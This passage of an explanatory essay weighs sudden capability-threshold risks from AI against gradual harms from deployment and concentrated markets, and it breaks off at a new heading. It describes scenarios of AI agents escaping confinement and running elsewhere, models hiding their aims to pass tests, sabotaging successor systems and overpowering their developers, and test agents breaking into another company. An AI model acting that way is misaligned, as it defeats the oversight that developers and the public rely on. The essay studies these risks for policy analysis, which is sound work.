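# Where the danger from advanced AI lies: capability thresholds, deployment and market structure

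## What the disagreement is about

Many researchers, company employees and officials think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe and lasting damage, but they disagree about where the danger lies. Some place it in the AI systems themselves. They argue that once a system can do certain things, such as design a dangerous virus or escape its operators' control, a single event may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Others place the danger in how far institutions come to depend on AI systems, how few companies supply them and how much those companies gain by hurrying. A government that takes the first view will want to test new systems before anyone uses them, and may forbid some, while one that takes the second will put more effort into competition law, jobs and what its own ministries buy.

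Suppose a company trains a system that is better than its own engineers at AI research and, before any customer has seen it, sets thousands of copies to work on the next version. The copies find a flaw in the network that confines them, spread to outside computers and keep running there after the company has switched off the originals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of such escaped copies as one possible result of a rapid jump in ability. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In another scenario, someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology follows a model's instructions and releases a virus. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must manufacture vaccines, ship them and give them to one patient at a time.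 AI may therefore speed up the attack more than the defence.

Now suppose that no AI system does anything remarkable. A tax office, a hospital group and a bank each hand more decisions to AI models, all bought from the same two suppliers. The clerks who did the work leave, and nobody trains new ones. When a model misjudges a certain kind of case, it makes the same mistake at once in every office that uses it. A legislature that wants to restrain the suppliers finds that its departments would stop working without them. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments already exercise more and more of their authority through privately built systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study drawing on 272 experts, lists overreliance as a risk and describes it as a slow loss of human agency and judgment.

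Public figures divide roughly along this line. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), by the Washington State broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that building AI far smarter than people with today's methods would go "catastrophically wrong". The same piece cites the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will stand between people and most of what they read. Derek Levine, a commentator writing in Asia Times, also worries about a few companies and states having power over information, and calls the fear of runaway systems misplaced. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk too, but says he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material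 risk of extinction.

The camps overlap more than these statements suggest. Chan and colleagues start from a jump in ability, but one of the dangers they see in it is political, since whoever holds the new systems first might out-think every institution that ought to restrain them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, also reports concerns about both capability and power. In 18 interviews researchers said automated AI research would amplify all other AI risks, and in six they said one company or country might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

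### Terms

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most models today learn to do so from data. An AI system is a model with additions such as a chat window, filters or access to other software. An agent is a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, for example by running code on other computers. These definitions follow *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

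A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it ever does it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a new kind of serious harm becomes possible, or at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the thresholds that Anthropic had set for itself by then. One was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical education. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic chose these thresholds, and serious harm may become possible at a lower or higher level of ability. It is also hard to tell when a model has reached them. According to the same assessment, only one of the company's thresholds was defined in numbers, and the company had not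 explained how it would measure that one.

Deployment means putting a system to use, either by releasing it to customers (public deployment) or by using it inside the developer (internal deployment). Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households. It can be fast but very uneven. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by late 2025, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably stayed below 10 per cent.

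Market structure is how many firms supply a product, how large each is, and how easily other firms can enter or customers can leave. Concentration is the degree to which the development, supply or control of AI is in the hands of a few actors, and it matters which of the three is concentrated. If a country had fifty companies selling AI services that all ran on models from two developers, supply would look open but development would be concentrated. A single ministry with authority over every model in the country would concentrate control, however many companies there were.

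### Three questions in one

Very little of the dispute seems to be about values. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down opinions about AI, voiced by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast since 2018, into their premises. They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk (human extinction or a collapse without recovery) with 106 pessimistic ones. Where a pair clashed, they looked for root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40 per cent of the roots and forecasts another 26 per cent. Claims about present facts made up only 19 per cent of the roots, though they were 39 per cent of the premises.

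The study relies on an unrepresentative sample, podcast guests, and on language models to do the sorting. It also groups speakers by how worried they are rather than by where they locate the danger. Still, its comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy is closely relevant here. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. People often argue about these two questions as if they were one, and combine them with a third, where the cause of the danger lies.

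One disagreement is about how fast the harm would arrive. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a highly capable system causes one abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. Accumulative risk can still end in a quick collapse. Damage might build for twenty years, pass a tipping point beyond which it feeds on itself, and then bring society down in weeks. Calling an AI catastrophe "sudden" or "gradual" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the word describes the build-up or the collapse.

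The disagreement is about whether the cause of harm lies in the model, in how people use it, or in the market. One way to find out is to imagine changing one factor and keeping the rest the same. For example, would the harm still happen if fifty evenly matched firms had the model instead of one, or if only the developer's own staff ever used it? The existing vocabulary is a poor guide because "systemic risk" has two nearly opposite meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what models can do. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

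The disagreement is also about when someone could still intervene. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, the chance comes before the jump. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must therefore prepare in advance, since events would move too fast for ordinary lawmaking. Slow harm leaves more time but no obvious date on which to act. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

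The gradual account is incomplete, because concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a convincing path must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and other writers on gradual harm contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, so society slides towards disaster without strikes, boycotts or angry voters. The objection is fair up to a point, since resistance is likely, but that resistance may come too late or fail.

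The answers to the three questions combine freely, as a handful of scenarios will show.

| Scenario | Speed | Where the cause lies | Last good moment to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape their developer and keep running elsewhere | Sudden | The model | Before internal deployment |
| A user makes a virus with a model's help | Sudden | The model and its use | Before public deployment, or before the parameters go online |
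| A small group seizes power with AI systems that nobody else has | Sudden | The model and concentrated control | While rivals still have comparable systems |
| Offices hand over decisions until nobody can take them back | Slow | Use | Over many years, at rising cost |
| One supplier's model fails in every hospital at once | Slow build-up, sudden failure | Use and concentrated supply | While hospitals can still switch |

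Using AI to seize power requires both a very capable model and concentrated control of it, so neither camp's account explains this danger alone. If twenty rival organisations have the same very capable model, it gives none of them a decisive edge. A monopoly on a weak model gives its owner a profitable business and perhaps not much more. Evidence that one condition matters is therefore not evidence against the other.

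### Five tests

The two views lead to different expectations about what people can observe now, before any catastrophe has happened.

1. Does dangerous ability rise steeply or smoothly? A steep rise favours the threshold view, because it leaves little time to react. Chan and colleagues think one possible if AI systems begin to build better AI systems in a fast loop (an intelligence explosion), though they also list brakes on the loop, among them limited computing power and training runs that can take three months or more. One researcher in the interview study expected change to be gradual and visible. A good deal depends on what one measures. Suppose an attack takes 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at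 99 per cent, 82 per cent. Skill at the steps has risen smoothly while the danger has jumped, so the useful measurements are those of whole harmful tasks.

2. Does harm occur before public release? If the danger lies in ability, it is present as soon as the model exists on the developer's own computers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asks developers at the least to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026. If the danger lies in mass use, little should go wrong until the customers arrive. Harm before release counts against a pure diffusion account, though a small accident in a laboratory is a long way from showing that a larger one would be irreversible.

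3. Does harm grow with use or with capability? The clean comparison would hold one of them fixed: watch an old model while millions more people take it up, then watch a far better model that has few users. Such comparisons are rare. Better models attract more users, and the two curves climb together.

4. Does competition lower safety effort? Sharma and Monalisa describe companies that each see the danger and each conclude that they cannot slow down, because a rival will not. This is a race, a contest in which arriving first pays so well that each developer gives up some safety for speed. Proof of it would support the market view, but the threshold view can use it too, since a race may be what carries a developer across a threshold with poor safeguards. The accident would then be a shared hazard, a danger that one developer creates and that falls on all developers and everyone else. Naam,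 for his part, wants more competition, on the ground that several rival developers are much less risky than one. People who blame market structure thus disagree about which market would be safer.

5. Do users of the same few models suffer the same failures? Imagine a hundred hospitals, each with a different model that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on any given day. About one hospital a day has trouble, and more than five almost never do. If all hundred use a single model with the same failure rate, nothing happens on most days, and about one day in a hundred every hospital fails. The average number of failures is identical. Only in the second arrangement can patients not go to the hospital down the road. The gradual view expects failures to cluster in this way as supply concentrates, whereas the threshold view does not depend on it.

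The evidence on these tests is uneven. Bengio and colleagues find solid observational data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but mostly modelling, laboratory studies and theory on risks that depend on future abilities. Theory can establish whether a route to harm is coherent and what it assumes. Controlled experiments can isolate one cause, though in an artificial setting. Observation of deployed systems and markets can show what happens at scale, but the effects of several causes are usually hard to separate. Case reports prove that an event can happen but don't show how often it does, and surveys record what informed people expect, which may be wrong.

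## The theoretical case for a decisive capability threshold

There are three main arguments for expecting danger from AI to rise abruptly at some level of ability. The oldest is that AI systems able to do AI research will speed up their own improvement. Another is that developers get no second attempt at controlling a system that can overpower them. The third is about misuse. Among hundreds of millions of users, there is probably somebody who would like to kill a great many people, and one model good enough to help them would be enough. These arguments need to be tested separately, because a person who thinks an intelligence explosion through self-improvement is impossible can still accept the argument about misuse.

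### Machines that design better machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. If people built a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than any person could, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". But this conclusion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, a premise Good did not state. The second machine might be 10 per cent better than the first and the third only 1 per cent better than the second, with the gains continuing to shrink until progress halts.

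Suppose one unit of improvement in AI makes AI research better by enough to yield r further units. Those yield r² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + r + r² + r³ + ... If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. As AI takes over one research task after another, r might rise by a hundredth at a time, and at first the effect would be hard to notice. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total only from 2 to 2.5, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

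The formula leaves out time, though, which makes the threshold look sharper than it would feel to anyone living through it.

| r | Total after 7 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 9.5 | 57 | No limit |

If each round takes three months, a world with r at 1.1 will have made less than twice as much progress after 21 months as a world with r at 0.9, but more than six times as much after five years. If r is exactly 1, every round brings the same gain, so progress is steady rather than explosive.

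The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time needed for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord does not think anything real becomes infinite; the model must stop describing reality before that date. He also finds a kind of growth that eventually outpaces every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. On his account, a period of very fast progress would probably end when developers could not make the rounds any shorter.

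### Replacing the researchers

The current version of the argument starts with AI systems that can do the work of a developer's research staff, rather than with Good's all-surpassing machine. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. They equate a researcher's day of work with about half a million tokens, so this output would match that of 20 million researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. The researcher figure could be roughly ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

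Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, so progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI. They suppose that the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Under these assumptions, progress would be ten times as fast as now after about a year and a half.

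Those estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent ranges run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades away. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but also note an error in the other direction, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

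A larger research workforce also needs chips to run the experiments that test its ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Small experiments can already predict some things about larger models, and better researchers might learn to get more out of them. Training data is another constraint. AI systems can practise mathematics and coding on problems they make up themselves, because a computer can check the answers quickly, but in biology, checking an answer may mean waiting for cells to grow.

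Uneven automation could also stop the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts use the same amount of computing power at the start, reducing one part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, so progress comes in a spurt and then stops. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The worry is that the robot picks only the low-hanging ones.

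Revenue from better AI may ease some of these limits by paying for more chips. That feedback loop is slower than one through software, and it depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### How strong is the feedback now?

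Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems make AI progress speed up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. It happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

1. The growth in software efficiency for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so they put this at 1.
2. The gain in a model's ability from more efficient software. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, and estimate a gain of 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
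3. The extra research effort that one more point of ability provides. They have almost no direct evidence for this one, but for the product to exceed 1 it must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They then make a rough comparison with the last two years. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift (how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before). Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the uplift. Multiplying the three numbers gives an r of about 0.56, so in the series above each unit of improvement would eventually become 2.3 units. If the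 true uplift were twofold, r would be 0.28 and the total 1.4.

It would be wrong to treat 15 per cent as a firm line, however.

 

Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and all else equal, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent a point, which the 9 per cent estimate already exceeds. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders rose a hundredfold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues, so theirs is not a separate estimate.

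Developers could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and by measuring how much each new model speeds up whole projects. It would still be uncertain what millions of automated researchers would achieve, because economists have checked these growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody can test whether the models hold at far higher rates until something grows that fast.

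### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether it would depends, in his argument, on how long AI takes to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability. If this takes days, the first project may well finish before the second has started, but several projects will probably make the transition together if it takes decades.

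Ord points out that when one developer trails another by a fixed time, faster progress widens the gap in ability between them. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lag would amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace, about the gap between a model from October 2026 and one from June 2023.

The leader must still keep rivals from stealing or copying its work, and must turn better thinking into power before they respond. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a state might manage this. It is much less obvious that a leader could do so where it needs new factories, rare materials or laboratory results. Chan and colleagues concede that such needs might keep even superhuman systems from speeding up technology much, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that self-improvement removes these outside limits. Rivals might also attack first if they expected to fall behind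 for good. And an advantage is useless unless the leader is willing to press it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed the idea that the world will look ordinary until one project suddenly pulls far ahead. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, against about 3 per cent now, so the change would be obvious. People who expect a jump often point to human evolution, because human brains are not so different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans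 have built rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage.

This is a good argument against a sudden jump without warning, but a weaker one against a threshold, because r can rise smoothly and still pass 1. The economic warning might not come in time either, because AI could become much better at writing and testing AI software while remaining mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Christiano himself no longer sounds reassured. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

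### Only one attempt

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depends on developers building a system that could take over if it tried. It does not require an intelligence explosion, so it applies even if developers reach that capability slowly.

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals line by line. They train it until it behaves well, and good behaviour does not reveal what it is aiming at.
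2. While systems are too weak to take over, a failure of control does limited damage, and developers can learn from it.
3. Once a system is strong enough, a failure may leave nobody able to correct it.
4. Methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems must therefore work the first time on a stronger one.
5. Engineers rarely manage this with a new and complicated machine. Space probes, which nobody can go and repair after launch, have often failed despite careful tests on the ground.

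The third step is close to true by definition. It is harder to know how much tests on weak systems reveal about strong ones. A weak model may behave well because it has good aims or because misbehaving would get it nowhere. These two cases can look identical in a test, but they lead to different behavior once the model is strong enough to succeed by misbehaving.

Smaller steps between models would make it more likely that a method of control breaks before failure is fatal. Suppose the method is bound to break somewhere between a harmless model and one able to take over, and is equally likely to break at each step. With ten steps, there is a one in ten chance that it first breaks at the last step, where failure is fatal. With two steps, the chance is one in two. Rapid self-improvement would make the problem worse because it would make the steps larger. Ord likewise argues that larger jumps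 take away society's opportunity to learn from moderately powerful systems. But the calculation assumes that people notice when a method breaks. A system that could tell a test from real use, and had a reason to hide its aims, might pass the tests at every step.

Researchers could also use weaker systems to control stronger ones. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may speed up safety research, but say that reliable oversight by AI is an unsolved problem and that a system with bad aims could sabotage its successors. Anthropic also accepts in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of losing control.

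Researchers can already study some of this by looking for hidden aims in existing models and checking whether a method that works on one generation still works on the next. Repeated failures would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, while repeated successes would count against it but never conclusively, because no safe experiment can include the step at which failure is irreversible.

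### One user in millions

The misuse argument applies even if the AI system has no ambitions of its own. Some people want to cause mass death but lack the skill. If a model's safeguards fail and it gives one of them that skill, a single attack that spreads faster than anyone can stop it is enough to cause mass death.

Even if a model does the average user far more good than harm, the danger from the few who would misuse it is just as great. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten million of the 700 million weekly users, or 70 people, would try to start a pandemic. If each has one chance in 10,000 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.7 per cent. It rises to 7 per cent if each has one chance in 1,000, and to 50 per cent if each has one in 100.

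The risk of misuse in this calculation depends on deployment as well as ability. A safeguard that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would bring the 50 per cent back down to 0.7 per cent, and so would giving access to only one in every 100 users, even if chosen at random. Open-weight models lack both protections, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

The first model able to help attackers matters most because, once it exists, everyone else has limited time to prepare. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that held for dangerous biological skills, a developer that kept its own model secure would give the rest of the world about four months to prepare before an open model caught up. That is too short to vaccinate a population. It may be long enough to repair software, since defenders can use the same AI systems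 as attackers to find flaws, although organisations are often slow to install the repairs.

The premise most open to doubt is that a lack of knowledge holds would-be attackers back. Growing a dangerous microbe also takes equipment, practice and patience. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, and its attempts to spread anthrax are not known to have killed anyone. The case can support either side, because the sect failed despite its resources, but partly because it used a strain meant for animal vaccines, a mistake that a competent adviser might have caught.

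Experiments can measure whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with a model's help, but they have to use harmless stand-ins for the real weapon, which leaves some doubt about the final steps. The number of people who would make the attempt if it became easy is even harder to estimate, because few have tried so far and the difficulty may have deterred others.

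## The theoretical case for gradual harm through deployment

The arguments for a threshold all involve a system that can do something new and terrible. Other writers ask what would happen if AI systems improved only gradually while firms, ministries and households gave them more and more work. Several of these writers think people could lose control of their institutions this way, even if no system tried to take it. They disagree about what would cause the loss, and other writers doubt that people would let it happen.

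### Getting what can be measured

A year after *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano described a slower kind of disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues in the first half that developers have to score what a system does in order to train it. Clicks, sales and complaints are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether readers understand the world better or customers were right to buy. Machine learning therefore improves people's ability to get what they can measure much more than their ability to get what they want. Christiano thought this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

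Suppose a police chief has to halve the number of reported burglaries. Officers can prevent burglaries, or they can make reporting one so tedious that victims give up. The chief gives the job to an AI system that tries thousands of patrol schedules and thousands of versions of the online reporting form, and keeps whatever lowers the count for the least money. Reports fall by half, but burglaries fall by only a tenth. The chief is promoted, and the neighbouring force buys the same system. If the city then switches to judging the police by a survey of how safe residents feel, the system will start looking for ways to raise the survey scores instead.

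People pursued bad targets long before AI. The LessWrong post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* says the argument for gradual harm requires the gap between easy and hard goals to be much larger for machine-learning systems than for people and the institutions they run. Otherwise AI would only add to a problem that schools and hospitals have had for decades.

The second half of Christiano's post is closer to the familiar story of an AI takeover. Training may happen to produce systems that try to increase their own power and numbers. Such systems tend to spread unless developers remove them, as organisms that reproduce well do, and they eventually come into conflict with people.

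In the discussion below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the halfway state of the first scenario would not last. He argued that if people have AI systems that more or less do what they intend, they will use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as social-media feeds that maximise clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such harms, they will soon lose nearly everything else. YouTube provides some precedent for the hopeful outcome, since it at first recommended whatever attracted clicks and later changed its system to learn from viewers' feedback. But a company has less reason to fix a measure that pleases its customers while harming them than one that annoys them.

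Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano wrote that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also said that "slow" did not mean decades. He expected AI systems capable of this kind of harm to appear only shortly before explosive technological change, so machines might openly take over within about a year of things going wrong. He emphasized the earlier phase because it included the last chances to act. The harm in his scenario builds gradually, but it might look quick to an outside observer.

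### Many small harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on the connections between parts of society, not on any one flaw in how developers train AI. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, the disturbances amplify each other, and each round leaves society less able to recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that combines six social risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and the infringement of rights.

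In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake evidence is so common that people can hardly argue about facts. Citizens who suspect somebody is always watching keep their opinions to themselves. Criminals use internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to attack larger targets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments with a crisis at home cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

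Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" can bring it down, but the trigger in this story, a blackout across three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the years of erosion and how much from the attack. A bank failure or a regional power cut would have been a clearer example, because societies have survived many of those.

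Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is a mixed example, because the same connections let scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and companies ship vaccines across the world, and most economies recovered.

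Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes second-order harm from non-linear harm. Second-order harm follows from an earlier harm, as when mass unemployment leads to political breakdown. Non-linear harm occurs when minor faults interact in a tightly linked system and cause a failure out of all proportion to any of them. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes both, and they call for different remedies. A government can break the link between unemployment and unrest by supporting people who lose their jobs, but it needs spare capacity, such as backup generators and a second supplier, to protect against interacting faults. Chin also treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk from the sudden kind, and notes that frontier developers typically base their capability tests on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

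A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how gradual damage can lead to sudden collapse. Society starts with a stock of resilience at its maximum of 100 points. Repair adds 5 points a year, while damage removes 2 points in the first year, 3 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. The stock is 64 after year 12 and 55 after year 13. A shock that removes 60 points would leave society with 4 points at the end of year 12, but would exhaust the stock and destroy society a year later, even though damage grows by only one point in year 13, as it does every year.

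The outcome changes completely if repair can grow as well.

| Yearly repair | Stock after year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 13 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 100 | 90 | 64 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts at 5, grows by half a point a year | 100 | 99.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 61 | 54.5 |
| Starts at 5, grows by 1 point a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If repair grows as fast as damage, the stock never falls. If it grows half as fast, the shock becomes fatal in year 20 instead of year 13. Anyone who predicts collapse therefore has to show that AI does more damage every year and explain why courts, voters, engineers and regulators would not get better at repair at the same pace.

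The table also shows that a warning may come late. For the first four years the stock stays at 100 in every row, although damage has risen from 2 to 5. Someone who watched only for signs of weakness would see none, so it would be better to track damage and repair separately. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, along with computer simulations of how the risks combine. She accepts that researchers do not yet have good methods for deciding when disruptions have become critical. There is also no unit for resilience, so the numbers here are made up.

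### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why repair might fail. It argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and more or less willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI could end it in the economy, government and culture at about the same time.

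Kulveit and colleagues start their economic argument from two American figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and the share of output that pays for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. Companies grow coffee, ship it and serve it because people want coffee and have wages to buy it with. If AI systems do the work, people lose those wages and companies shift production towards whoever has the money instead. Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI, since a firm that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than one that does not. Expectations also speed up the change, because a student who thinks AI will soon do a job has little reason to train for it, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. The skill then disappears before AI has fully replaced it.

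Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. If the model is right, a long period of rising pay would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and officials, and to obey without constant force. Even a dictator has to worry that the police may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people and tend to give them less say in government. If the police and army were also largely automated, such a state would have few people left who could refuse its orders.

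The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for its citizens may matter more for winning rights than for keeping them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues' point about the police partly answers this objection, because a pensioner's vote counts only if people, including officials and ultimately soldiers, uphold the result.

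Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in terms of ideas that compete to spread. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, which limited the harm it could do, because a belief that destroyed its followers lost the people who passed it on. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange ideas among themselves would loosen that limit. The example they give is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading because they found it funny, so the case is at most weak evidence that ideas can survive without human interest.

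Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to protect people from another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Their welfare would then depend on the state staying benevolent. Meanwhile, AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

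Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways the process could end. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues count even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, a value judgement that people who care mostly about living well might not share. The harsher version also requires that AI systems or their owners want the resources people live on, and that no court or army stops them from taking those resources.

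### Would people fight back?

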